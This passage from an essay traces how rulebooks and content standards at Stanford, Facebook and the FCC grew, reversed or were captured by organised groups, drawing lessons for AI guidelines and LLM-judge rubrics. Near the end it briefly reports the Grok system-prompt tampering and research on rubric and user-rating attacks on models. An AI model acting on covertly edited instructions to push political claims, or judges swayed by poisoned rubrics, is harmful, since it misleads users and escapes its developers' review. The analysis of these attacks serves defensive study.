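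Stanford's rulebook grew because the university created rules faster than it dropped them. Vakkuri (2002), in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a Finnish review of the book, reports that this growth wasn't exponential and had no direct link to the university's own growth from 500 students to more than 12,000. New administrative rules tended to follow particular problems, such as cuts in public funding, new government regulation or the opening of new departments. Academic rules depended less on outside events. The nearest thing to a wave of user complaints was the student protests of the late 1960s over the Vietnam War and other issues. Many of Stanford's later regulations go back to decisions from those years.

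Related rules tended to change at about the same time, apparently because people looking at one rule notice problems in similar ones. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of the number of complaints. For example, one complaint about a chatbot's sympathy could lead editors to rewrite the sections on apologies, humour and emojis.

March and colleagues also divided the history into regimes, periods in which the rules shared one framework. One began in 1961, when the university introduced an administrative guide. The people in charge generally thought the rules of their own regime were sensible, and they created and revised fewer rules within a regime than during the change from one to the next. A guideline might therefore look settled only because nobody is questioning its framework. OpenAI changed the framework when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as did Anthropic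 when it replaced its list of principles. A count of small edits in the preceding months wouldn't have predicted either change.

Schulz (1998) found that a large American research university made new rules more slowly as its existing rules accumulated. Schulz's explanation is that an organisation with many rules handles most situations by routine, so its staff recognise fewer experiences as new and learn less. If that is right, a falling number of new rules can mean that the old ones cover most problems, or that people have stopped noticing the problems they don't cover.

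Other organisations have shown less restraint. In *The ecology of EU competition law* (2012), Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn counted the rules in the European Union's competition regulations and found that their number had increased drastically and was still rising, beyond what outside pressures could explain. Their later study of a Dutch gas company, *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2018), also found substantial growth in the number of rules. A text can also grow without new rules. *Weber and legal rule evolution* followed a law that expanded in bursts, mostly because legislators revised existing sections. Counting words as well as criteria therefore gives a better measure of whether a guideline is still growing.

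### Does revising a rule make it more stable?

At Stanford, the more often a rule had changed, the more likely it was to change again. Vakkuri compares these rules to the structure of degrees, which Finnish university reformers return to year after year. A common explanation in research on organisations is that people who have changed something get better at changing it and more confident. This would be bad for AI guidelines, since every edit to "be warm" would make another one more likely.

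But the pattern can appear even if revising a rule has no effect on whether it changes again. Suppose 50 of 100 rules cover volatile subjects and have a 50% chance of changing each year, while the other 50 cover quiet subjects and have a 10% chance. In the first year, 25 volatile rules and 5 quiet ones change. In the second year, 43% of those 30 rules will change again on average, compared with 24% of the other 70. The revised rules are more likely to change only because most of them cover volatile subjects.

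*The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) looked for this effect in two companies' rulebooks. Staff at a German bank changed its 246 personnel rules 655 times between 1970 and 1988. Of these rules, 103 never changed, while the other 143 changed between four and five times each on average. A manufacturer changed its 79 quality rules 99 times in under nine years.

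With the usual method, the bank's rules showed the same pattern as Stanford's, and the manufacturer's showed no clear effect. When Beck and colleagues compared each rule only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between subjects, rules in both companies became *less* likely to change with each revision. They concluded that revision gradually improves a rule until it needs less attention, and defended this view again in *Momentum or deceleration?* (2008).

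Their correction probably goes too far. If the bank changed a rule exactly once, that change came when the rule had no earlier changes, and every later month was quiet. Comparing the rule only with itself will therefore always suggest that the revision made it stable, even if the timing was pure chance. The same bias affects rules with more changes, but less strongly. Since the usual method is biased in the opposite direction, the true effect of revision could be small in either direction.

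A developer could settle the question for its own guideline with an experiment, which Stanford couldn't easily have done for its tenure rules. The developer could take 40 criteria that users dispute about equally often, revise a randomly chosen 20 now, leave the rest unchanged for three months, and see which group attracts more new complaints.

*Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) discusses settings in which the longer a rule has gone unchanged, the less likely people are to revise it and the more likely they are to suspend it. Schulz's computer simulation reproduced this pattern by assuming that organisations tolerate outdated rules until they are beyond repair. A rule that has gone unchanged for a long time may therefore still work, or everybody may have learned to ignore it.

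In November 1989, after 19 years of mostly piecemeal change, the German bank redesigned its rulebook. It merged some rules, shortened others and abolished those it didn't want, mainly to make the book smaller and easier to use. Beck and colleagues ended their analysis at the end of 1988 because the coming redesign had set off unusual changes long before it took effect. Their conclusion that rules become more stable therefore applies only to the period before the redesign.

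### How Facebook's nudity rules grew by exceptions

Facebook's written criteria are closer to an AI rubric, because moderators and classifiers apply them to huge numbers of individual posts. Dave Willner, who wrote much of the early rulebook, has recalled that around 2009 moderators had about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, and otherwise went by what felt wrong. The rulebook he wrote to replace it ran to about 15,000 words. In December 2018 The New York Times reported that it had obtained more than 1,400 pages of the company's moderation documents. The three figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the criteria clearly grew.

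Facebook's rule on nudity grew mainly because people objected to particular removals. The company used to delete breastfeeding photos that showed a nipple, and in 2008 mothers protested online and outside its offices. In 2013, after a petition by a woman with breast cancer, it said it allowed photos of mastectomy scars. By mid-2014 it had stopped removing breastfeeding photos merely because a nipple was visible, and its rewritten public standards of March 2015 listed breastfeeding, mastectomy scars and nudity in works of art as exceptions.

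In September 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack. Its rule against images of naked children had no exception for historical photographs. A Norwegian newspaper editor protested in an open letter, and when Norway's prime minister posted the picture, Facebook removed her post too. Within days it allowed the photograph. The dispute also led to an exception that could apply to almost any rule. The following month Facebook announced that it would allow more posts that broke its rules if they were newsworthy or important to the public.

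Later exceptions drew very fine distinctions. In October 2020, after the model Nyome Nicholas-Williams and others complained that Instagram, which Facebook owns, had removed their photos, the company decided to allow photos of people holding or cupping their own breasts but not squeezing them. A moderator looking at a still photograph has to guess which is happening.

These edits resemble judges' distinctions, since each keeps the general rule and exempts a class of cases. Most of the exceptions seem sensible, and the company doesn't appear to have withdrawn the main ones. But the software didn't always apply them. In January 2021, in one of its first decisions, the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its moderation, ruled on a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms. An automated system had removed the post even though the rules already permitted it.

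Two years later the Board overturned decisions to remove photos of a transgender and non-binary couple with bare chests and covered nipples. It objected that the exceptions to the rule on female nipples had become extensive and confusing. Although the rule had reached that state through a long series of reasonable repairs, the Board recommended replacing it with criteria that don't depend on sex or gender.

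### Reversals in the hate-speech rules

The hate-speech rules had a rougher history. The table shows some of the main changes and the pressure that came before them, but that order doesn't prove that the pressure caused the changes.

| Date | Change | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Promised to review its guidelines and retrain moderators | Women's groups publicised posts that joked about rape; some advertisers withdrew |
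| Early 2016 | Gave migrants some protection | Criticism in Germany during the refugee crisis |
| March 2019 | Banned support for white nationalism and separatism | Objections from civil rights groups; the Christchurch mosque attacks |
| August 2020 | Banned blackface and claims that Jews control the world | An advertisers' boycott in July |
| October 2020 | Banned Holocaust denial | A campaign by Holocaust survivors |
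| July 2024 | Removed more attacks on "Zionists" that really refer to Jews or Israelis | Complaints about antisemitism after October 2023 |
| January 2025 | Dropped several bans, mainly on statements about gender and sexual orientation | Years of conservative complaints about censorship |

Some of the odder results of Facebook's rules came from applying a neat principle consistently. In June 2017 ProPublica published a training slide on which moderators had to choose the group that the rules protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Race and sex were protected traits, but driving and age weren't, and a group defined by one protected and one unprotected trait got no protection. Facebook later counted age as a protected trait when it appeared with another protected trait. Users could hardly have complained about the principle before the leak,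 because they had no way of knowing about it. In April 2018 the company published most of its detailed guidelines and began to let users appeal when it removed individual posts for nudity or hate speech.

Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial reversed its earlier policy. In July 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had said that Facebook shouldn't remove such posts just because they were wrong. When he announced the ban in October 2020, he cited evidence of rising antisemitic violence and said his thinking had changed. The change fits the definition of a considered decision better than that of drift.

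The war in Ukraine led to a faster correction. In March 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, temporarily let users in some countries call for violence against Russian invaders. The first wording was too broad to defend, and within days Meta narrowed it to make clear that the exception didn't cover Russians in general or calls to kill a head of state.

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate-speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it substantially. Its changes included dropping a ban on comparing women to household objects and allowing users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the old rules had restricted ordinary political debate and that too many removals were mistakes. The ban on Holocaust denial stayed. The policy therefore changed sharply on some subjects and hardly at all on others, rather than simply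 returning to an earlier version.

Meta changed how it applied its rules on the same day. Its automated systems would concentrate on severe violations, and for less serious ones it would generally wait until somebody reported the post. This makes enforcement depend more on who is willing to complain. A slur may now stay up in a group whose members all enjoy it, because none of them will report it.

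In May 2025 Meta said mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The fall may be real, but as with OpenAI's compliance scores, it is hard to attribute to the written rules because enforcement changed at the same time. A company that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake, even if its judgment has not improved. A fair test would also count the harmful posts Meta now leaves up.

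The Oversight Board criticised the January changes in April. It said Meta had announced them hastily and outside its normal procedure, and it asked the company to assess their effects on human rights. It also recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the policy. But the Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave the posts up in two disputed cases about transgender people.

### What can be compared

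| Record | Growth of the text | Reversals | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss rule, 1970–2005 | More decisions, and more exceptions in the last decade | Some within states; a national trend that turned round | Apparent for about 20 years, then lost |
| Stanford's rules, 1891–1987 | More rules created than dropped, but not exponentially | Little evidence either way | Calmer within a regime than between regimes |
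| Facebook's nudity rules | One general ban with many exceptions | Few | The core has lasted; the exceptions kept coming |
| Facebook's hate-speech rules | Large growth, then deletions in 2025 | Several, including Holocaust denial and gender | Little sign of it by 2025 |

The text grew longer in all these records, but some rules stayed much more stable than others. Facebook's nudity rules expanded around a fairly steady core, perhaps because most people who wanted to allow breastfeeding photos didn't object to a ban on pornography. Disputes about hate speech were often about the principle itself. An editor can't satisfy both a campaign to add a protected group and a campaign to remove it. This explanation rests on one company's history, so it is a reason to watch criteria more closely when people dispute their principle, but it doesn't establish a general pattern.

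Of the three, Stanford's rules resemble an AI rubric the least. They told people how to run a university, and the research recorded changes to them but no matching verdicts, so we don't know what difference the edits made. The courts left verdicts with written reasons, and we can compare states as separate groups of editors. But no court decided the disputes of 1975 again under the law of 2005, and the parties chose which disputes the judges would see. Facebook has both the text of its rules and the verdicts. Outsiders can follow the text through Meta's change log and the Platform Governance Archive, a public collection of old platform policies, but they can't see most of the removed posts or the private instructions to moderators.

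A developer with an LLM judge could avoid most of these gaps. To replay a record as long as the economic loss rule's, it would apply 36 yearly versions of a guideline to the same 461 cases, which takes 16,596 verdicts. The study of Google's search summaries described earlier had well over twice that many criteria. By comparing the verdicts, the developer could see which edit changed which verdicts and whether a later edit changed them back. One judge model could grade all the cases under every version. The developer wouldn't need to have planned the test in advance, as long as it had kept the old texts and cases.

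The replay would still miss how plaintiffs in the courts learned which claims worked and brought different ones, because a batch of cases from 1975 contains none of the later claims. Similarly, if users of a chatbot learn that complaints using the word "unsafe" get a faster response than those using "cold", last year's cases won't show how the guideline handles the new complaints. The developer would have to add a new sample each year and report its results separately from those for the old batch.

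## How organised groups and insiders capture criteria

A user who discovers that the word "unsafe" in a complaint gets a faster response than "cold" may use that knowledge once or twice. An organisation that complains every month can plan its complaints with that knowledge, and may gradually move the criteria towards its own preferences. People who control the editing can move the criteria towards their own preferences without complaining.

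### Why a few people can outweigh millions

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little to lose. Suppose a chatbot's guideline contains the sentence "Mention a free alternative when you recommend paid software." If the developer deleted it, ten software companies would each gain $200,000 a year and ten million users would each lose 50 cents. The users' total loss of $5 million would be much bigger than the companies' total gain of $2 million. But each company could afford to pay someone to lobby the developer for months, while a user who spent ten minutes complaining would probably value that time at more than 50 cents.

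Olson mainly had economic interests in mind. Television viewers who object to swearing earn nothing by complaining, so his theory doesn't explain why they care enough to do it. But it suggests why a website that reduces a complaint to a few clicks can make such a difference.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a regulator can keep out competitors or keep prices high, and that politicians supply it in exchange for votes and money. He found, for example, that in the early 1930s American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more closely with railways.

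Candeub, in *Shall Those Who Live by FCC Indecency Complaints*, describes a similar case in early American radio. For much of the 1920s, anyone could start a station by mailing a postcard to the Department of Commerce. From 1927 a federal commission gave licences to stations that served the "public interest", and business lobbyists dominated its proceedings. By 1932 the number of stations allowed to broadcast at night had fallen from 565 to 397, and the commission's decisions had put several small religious stations out of business. Candeub's history is a sketch meant to persuade religious conservatives that regulation harms them, but it illustrates how much influence a vague criterion gives to the people who take part in interpreting it.

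The legal scholar Marc Galanter described a further advantage in 1974. "Repeat players", such as insurers, go to court often, while "one-shotters", such as accident victims, may go only once. A repeat player can settle cases that might set a precedent unfavourable to it and fight those that might set a favourable one. It can accept losing many cases if it wins a rule that helps it in all the later ones. Similarly, the user who typed "cold" only wanted a better reply, but a group that complains every week can save its best example for when the editors are reconsidering the rule.

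### A million complaints about indecency

All three theories apply to American broadcasting, though none fits perfectly. Federal law bans obscene, indecent and profane language on the air. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the ban, allows indecent material only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when fewer children are listening. It relies on complaints rather than monitoring programmes itself. In the early 2000s many of these complaints came from the Parents Television Council (PTC), a Los Angeles campaign group whose members could complain through a form on its website.

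The figures below come from the FCC's *Indecency Complaints and NALs*, a table of complaints and proposed fines.

| Year | Complaints | Programmes complained about | Proposed fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 111 | 111 | $48,000 |
| 2001 | 346 | 152 | $91,000 |
| 2002 | 13,922 | 389 | $99,400 |
| 2003 | 166,683 | 375 | $440,000 |
| 2004 | 1,405,419 | 314 | $7,928,080 |
| 2005 | 233,531 | 1,550 | $0 |

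The total for 2003 was originally reported as much higher. In February 2004 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, told senators that the agency had received over 240,000 complaints in 2003. The FCC's *Indecency Complaints and NALs* (2004), an earlier edition of the table, gives 202,032. Under any of these totals, complaints rose sharply while the number of programmes they concerned fell slightly. The average programme on the list drew about 2 complaints in 2001 and 444 in 2003.

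In *Testimony of Michael K. Powell*, Powell (2004) mentioned the fall in the number of programmes but still took the rise in complaints as evidence that Americans were "taking unfavorable notice" of coarser television. A simpler explanation was the PTC's own filings, which made up 99.8% of complaints in 2003, according to an FCC estimate obtained by the trade magazine Mediaweek and reported in ArtsJournal's *99 Percent Of FCC Complaints Made By One Group*. If that is right, everyone else sent between about 330 and 480 complaints, depending on the total used, which is close to the 346 that the FCC received from everybody in 2001.

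The estimate may be too high. Fox News' *TV Watchdogs Bark About Indecency* reported that the FCC didn't have the resources for a full accounting. Broadcasting & Cable's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes* reported that the FCC logged 23,547 complaints in July 2005, and that the PTC's website claimed 23,542 of them. But the FCC also logged 6,161 complaints between April and June, when the PTC filed none, so either other groups were running their own campaigns or many more individuals had started to complain.

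The FCC had also changed how it counted complaints. Until July 2003 it treated identical e-mails from one group's campaign as a single complaint, but it then began to count each one separately, as the PTC had urged. In early 2004 it began to count a complaint more than once if the sender had sent it to several FCC offices. In the blog post *Questions about FCC Indecency Numbers* (Technology Liberation Front, 2005), the think-tank president Adam Thierer accuses the agency of letting campaigners "stuff the ballot box". An FCC source told Broadcasting & Cable that the first change was meant to help the agency track its workload.

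Thierer's criticism of the double counting is convincing. The earlier change is easier to defend, since the old method would have counted the same e-mail from 10,000 people as one complaint. That change also can't explain the fortyfold rise in complaints in 2002, which came before it.

The PTC said that every complaint came from a concerned person, while its critics said that most of those people hadn't seen the programme. Both may be true, since someone can sincerely object to a scene they have only read about. But their complaint is poor evidence of what viewers found offensive.

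### One word at the Golden Globes

On 19 January 2003 the singer Bono accepted a Golden Globe on live television and called the award "really, really, fucking brilliant". The FCC received just over 230 complaints, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Broadcasting & Cable's *Bono's F-Word Too Fleeting for FCC Action* reported that most came through a Parents Television Council (PTC) website.

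To count as indecent, a broadcast had to describe or depict sexual or excretory organs or activities and be patently offensive by the "contemporary community standards" for broadcasting. To decide whether it was offensive, the FCC considered how explicit the material was, whether it dwelt on the subject, and whether the broadcaster had included it to titillate or shock. Since 1987, the FCC had required "deliberate and repetitive use" if a complaint was only about swearing.

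In October 2003 the FCC's staff rejected the complaints on both conditions. Bono had used the word to mean "very", and had said it only once. The staff had recently cleared similar outbursts by the singer Cher, a baseball player and a football player.

The PTC asked the commissioners to overrule the staff, and in March 2004 they did. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2004) held that any use of the word has a sexual connotation, so Bono's remark met the first condition. It also held that a single use could be patently offensive and that earlier rulings to the contrary were no longer good law. As a separate ground, the commissioners found the word profane. The FCC's few earlier decisions on profanity had dealt with blasphemy.

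The commissioners didn't fine anyone, because their own precedents had allowed the broadcast. But they warned stations to expect penalties in future and advised them to delay live programmes long enough to bleep out a word.

This decision left the wording of the statute and the FCC's definition of indecency unchanged. The commissioners had changed how the FCC applied them, and the same broadcast went from permitted to forbidden within six months. Few disputes over written criteria allow such a direct comparison of two rulings on the same case.

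### Did the PTC capture the standard?

The commissioners clearly moved the standard towards the PTC's position. This counts as capture only if the PTC's control of the complaints caused the move and the public wanted something else, and both of those are much less clear.

Congress pressed for the same result. At a House hearing on 28 January 2004, Fred Upton, the Republican chairman of the telecommunications subcommittee, described hundreds of letters from constituents outraged by the staff's decision and called for its reversal. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the full committee, ridiculed the FCC for distinguishing between an adjective and a verb. Members of both parties supported a bill to raise the maximum fine tenfold, to $275,000. The hearing record, *Can You Say That on TV?* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2004), lists the PTC's president among the witnesses. Members of Congress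 were probably both representing their voters and passing on a campaign that had reached them by post.

Some commissioners needed little persuading. Copps, in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, called the staff's reasoning "ludicrous". Powell's position is harder to explain by conviction alone. PBS (2005) reported that he began his term calling for lighter regulation but later backed the largest indecency fines in the agency's history.

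The crackdown began before the Super Bowl of 1 February 2004, which is sometimes treated as its start. At the hearing four days before the game, Upton had already reported that the commissioners were seeking to reverse the Golden Globes ruling. During the halftime show, the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The FCC received over 540,000 complaints, more than any television event had ever drawn (Powell 2004, *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*). It later fined CBS's parent company, Viacom, $550,000. The Super Bowl may have hardened the commissioners' position.

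The Super Bowl complaints also reflect a much wider reaction than usual. CNN/Money (2004) reported that Mediaweek excluded them when it attributed nearly all other complaints from 2003 and 2004 to the PTC, although the PTC had encouraged people to complain about the Super Bowl too. The halftime show had an estimated 92 million viewers, according to *FCC tackles network indecency* in AFA Journal, another campaign group's magazine. If each complaint came from a different viewer, about 0.6% of viewers complained. In a poll Powell cited, 47% of Americans called the incident "a new low in bad taste", which suggests that the complainers had substantial but not overwhelming support.

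In January 2005 the FCC rejected 36 PTC complaints at once, about programmes including *Friends*, *The Simpsons* and *Will & Grace*, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Denies Three-Dozen Smut Complaints*. In one case, a tape showed that nobody had spoken the words the PTC objected to. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2005) explains 21 of the denials. The commissioners found that brief uses of "dick" and "bitch" weren't explicit or sustained enough to be patently offensive, and that the sexual innuendo was too vague. The PTC had therefore won a strict rule for one of the strongest swear words, but the FCC did not extend it to milder ones.

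These denials show that the FCC did not simply do what the PTC wanted. They are weaker evidence against Galanter's kind of influence, since a repeat player can lose 36 cases and still come out ahead if it wins one valuable rule, such as the one that made every live broadcaster worry about a single word after March 2004.

*In the Dark* (Belmas, Love and Foy, 2007) seems to contradict the 99.8% estimate. The researchers used a freedom of information request to obtain 261 complaints that the FCC had denied in 2004. Most came from individuals, none were form letters, and only 17 were identifiably from PTC members. But the FCC had removed names, and the researchers couldn't meaningfully identify 223 of the complainants. Their sample also excludes complaints about the Super Bowl and every complaint that succeeded.

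The way the FCC replied to complaints probably explains most of the discrepancy. Powell (2004) told Congress in writing that when many people complained about one programme, the FCC had usually replied only to the lead complainant or organisation. A file of complaints with the FCC's replies would therefore contain very few of the mass e-mails. Both findings can be true if the PTC sent most of the complaints but individuals received most of the replies.

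The file does show how badly the process suited one-shotters. In September 2003 a father near Jacksonville complained about swearing in the cartoons his children watched at 7 p.m. After 204 days he received a form letter of nearly two pages, asking him to refile with a tape, a transcript or a significant excerpt. The staff denied 36 of the 261 complaints for lack of context. The PTC had supplied both a transcript and a videotape for each of the 21 complaints covered by the January 2005 order. Because of that evidence, the commissioners themselves ruled on those complaints, though the PTC still lost.

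The courts didn't settle whether the FCC had been captured. A federal appeals court rejected the new approach in 2007, but in 2009 the Supreme Court held that the change of policy was not arbitrary. In 2012 the Court set aside the FCC's orders against broadcasters in related cases because they had not had fair notice of what the rules forbade. It left open whether the policy violated the right to free speech (Richard and Weinert, 2013, *Punting in the First Amendment's Red Zone*). The justices asked whether the agency had given adequate reasons and warnings, which doesn't show whether it was captured.

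By 2013 the FCC had cleared more than a million old complaints, 70% of its backlog, and had issued a notice asking whether it should pursue only egregious cases. The State Associations (2013), broadcasters' groups that opposed the indecency rules, cite this notice. The notice suggests that whatever influence the Parents Television Council had didn't last.

Candeub thinks complaints let conservative groups display their political strength, and politicians respond with fines to show that they have noticed. Nobody needs to fool the regulators for this to work, because a politician who knows that one group organised 100,000 e-mails still learns that the group can organise 100,000 people. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the idea that officials mistook the e-mails for a survey. It also means that exposing a campaign as organised may not reduce its influence.

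The biggest gap in the case for capture is still the lack of evidence about the public's view. Tauzin cited a survey in which more than four out of five parents worried that their children saw too much sex and violence on television. Parents could have that worry and still not want a station fined for one word from an excited singer. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the PTC dominated the complaint count in ordinary months and helped to win one important change in the standard, which Congress and some commissioners also wanted.

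### When the editors choose which complaints count

The pressure described so far comes from outside. Whoever controls the text of the criteria or pays for the service can have more influence than outsiders by deciding which complaints to act on.

An editor can do this through procedure. When the FCC asked for a tape or transcript, it favoured people who routinely recorded television. In 2001, when it received 346 complaints, it turned down 62 for lack of one. A settlement can also remove complaints from consideration. None of the 36 complaints the FCC rejected in January 2005 were about CBS programmes, because it had already dropped those in a settlement with the network's owner. Viewers who had complained about CBS therefore got no ruling, however strong their case.

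Advertisers have influence because they can withdraw money all at once. In 2017 several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after The Times of London reported that their advertisements were appearing beside extremist videos. Google promised to act more firmly against hateful and offensive material and tightened its rules on which videos could earn advertising money. Many video makers then complained that the new system had stopped harmless videos from earning money. The advertisers had good reason to object, but they cared more about avoiding embarrassing placements than about video makers' lost income, so the rules became stricter than a neutral editor might have made them.

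Governments can give some complaints legal force. A 2017 German law required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and threatened fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The original law had no matching penalty for removing a legal post, so platforms that wanted to avoid fines had a reason to take complaints from people who wanted a post removed more seriously than those from people who wanted it restored. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further by requiring public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must also accept users' complaints, but presumably will not drop that requirement however many they receive.

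An insider can change the criteria directly, without going through complaints. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated its policies and bypassed its normal review of prompt edits. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

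xAI didn't name the person or explain their motive, so outsiders have only the company's word that the edit was unauthorised. A system prompt isn't a rubric, but anyone who can edit one without review can probably edit the other. xAI's promise to publish its prompts was a sensible response, though it wouldn't reveal a change to the reward signals like OpenAI's in April 2025.

Users noticed the Grok edit quickly because the replies were so strange, but subtler edits are more worrying. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that edits to a rubric can pass benchmark checks and still shift a judge's preferences on other kinds of material. An outsider does not always need thousands of supporters, since *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings from one or a few users can alter a model for everyone.

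### When a minority is right

A small group can dominate the complaints because it wants control or because it has noticed a real fault. In the earlier example of a million users, the 2% who sent two-thirds of the complaints could be blind users who needed readable tables or people who wanted small talk banned. Suppose the developer makes the edit that each group asks for, and compares the guideline's verdicts with those of the small group and of everyone else:

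| Edit | Agreement with the small group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Make tables readable | 55% before, 90% after | 85% before, 84% after |
| Ban small talk | 55% before, 90% after | 85% before, 60% after |

The complaint records could look identical, and both groups would be equally pleased with the result. Only the last column shows that the ban on small talk left other users worse off.

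Falling agreement with the majority doesn't always indicate capture. A rule against racial abuse exists partly to protect people who would lose a vote on it. For rules like this, editors should ask for evidence of harm and check whether it supports the particular edit. The FCC's indecency rule, for example, is meant to protect children, who rarely complain. In the Golden Globes order, the commissioners argued that ignoring isolated swearing would lead to more of it, and cited a study of swearing on prime-time television and by young people. That is a reason to care about how much swearing is broadcast, but weak evidence that one word does enough harm to justify a fine.

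It also matters whether the group could get what it needs without changing everyone else's experience. Readable tables may not inconvenience other users, and people who dislike small talk can turn it off if the chatbot has a setting for it. If they still want a ban, they need to explain why other people's small talk harms them. FCC staff similarly advised a Houston mother who had complained about *America's Next Top Model* to block such programmes with the V-chip, a filter built into televisions. But the V-chip relies on ratings assigned in advance, so it can't catch an unexpected word in a live broadcast. On this point, the PTC had a better case about the Golden Globes than about most of the 36 programmes in its rejected complaints.

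Editors can also test how much pressure from a group is influencing them. They can give one team of reviewers the disputed reply and the group's argument, and another team the same material plus the number of complaints and the group's name. If both teams approve the edit, the argument was probably good enough without the campaign. If only the second team approves it, the editors are responding to pressure. Repeating the test with a different group's name on the same complaint would show whether they favour groups they like.

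## Choosing who judges: model juries, sampled publics and committees

A developer that acts on whatever complaints arrive has in effect chosen the people who complain as its judges. In the earlier example of a million users, 2% sent 67% of the complaints. If the developer picked a jury of 12 by drawing complaints at random, about eight jurors would come from that 2%, a mix few developers would choose deliberately.

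In the alternatives below, anyone can report a fault, but someone else decides whether to change the criteria. The judges may be a jury whose votes a model predicts, a sample of the public, people who usually disagree with one another, or a committee.

### Juries of predicted people

Developers often train content classifiers on labels from paid annotators. When the annotators disagree, the developer usually takes the majority's label, so an outnumbered group tends to be overruled when it disagrees with the rest. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed making the choice of annotators explicit. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment none of them had seen. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the software repeatedly draws juries with that makeup from the pool of annotators. It averages the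 predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues tried this on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). For a jury of 12, the average is

v = Σ (p_k × s_k) / 12

where p_k is the number of seats for group k and s_k is the rating the model predicts for that group. The comment counts as toxic if v is above 1.

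In a hypothetical example, the model predicts that people who consider religion important would give a comment mocking prayer an average rating of 1.6, and that everyone else would give it 0.6.

| Religious jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | (6.4 + 4.8) / 12 = 0.93 | Not toxic |
| 5 | 7 | (8.0 + 4.2) / 12 = 1.02 | Toxic |

Changing one seat reverses the verdict, although nobody has changed their opinion. The software can search for the smallest change that reverses a verdict, so the developer can see how much the verdict depends on the jury. The verdict may also depend on prediction errors. In a test on 550 real groups of ten annotators, the predicted group average was off by a mean of 0.27 points, about three times the gap between the two averages in the table.

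For the field evaluation, 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries for an imaginary platform, and the researchers analysed 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share they had among the original annotators. On average, their juries disagreed with a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Those comments were more divisive than the rest, with two random annotators disagreeing about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others.

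The change in jury make-up probably doesn't account for all of that 13.6%, because the standard classifier was also less accurate than the jury model even with the same mix of annotators, with an error of 0.41 points compared with 0.27. A cleaner test would have compared the moderators' juries with a predicted jury that had the same make-up as the original pool. The evaluation also couldn't show whether a real community would have preferred the new verdicts.

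### How well can a model stand in for a person?

The model's accuracy depended heavily on data from each annotator's earlier ratings. A classifier that made one prediction for everybody missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Group membership alone provided less than a third of the improvement.

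Developers can now tell an LLM judge to answer as, say, a 70-year-old conservative woman, which is cheaper than recruiting human raters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that studies of such prompts have found mixed and sometimes negative effects, and that a rater's own past annotations or values predict their judgments better than demographic labels do. Adding more detail to the persona doesn't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) examines cases where extra attributes lower agreement with humans, and cites evidence that differences between individuals often exceed differences between groups.

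Demographic traits can still help predict people's judgments. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of traits explained a substantial part of the variation in annotators' labels, whereas an earlier study that used one trait at a time had found no benefit. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that a group's average judgment is much easier to estimate than the judgments of its individual members. A developer is therefore more likely to succeed at predicting how older users in general would react to a sympathetic opening than at convincingly imitating a single older user.

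For a guideline such as "be warm", it seems safest to collect real ratings from some users in every group that matters and have a model predict the rest. The developer would have to refresh the real ratings, because a jury built on old ones will keep applying the standard they reflect. Predicted jurors don't deliberate, and they can't discover new criteria from unfamiliar kinds of reply, as the practitioners who used EvalGen did.

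### Asking a sample of the public

Real people can answer new questions, and a developer can select them without waiting for complaints. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions.

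The researchers then used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result, according to the summary in *C3AI* (2025). The public constitution had 75 principles, which Anthropic compared with an existing set of 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks.

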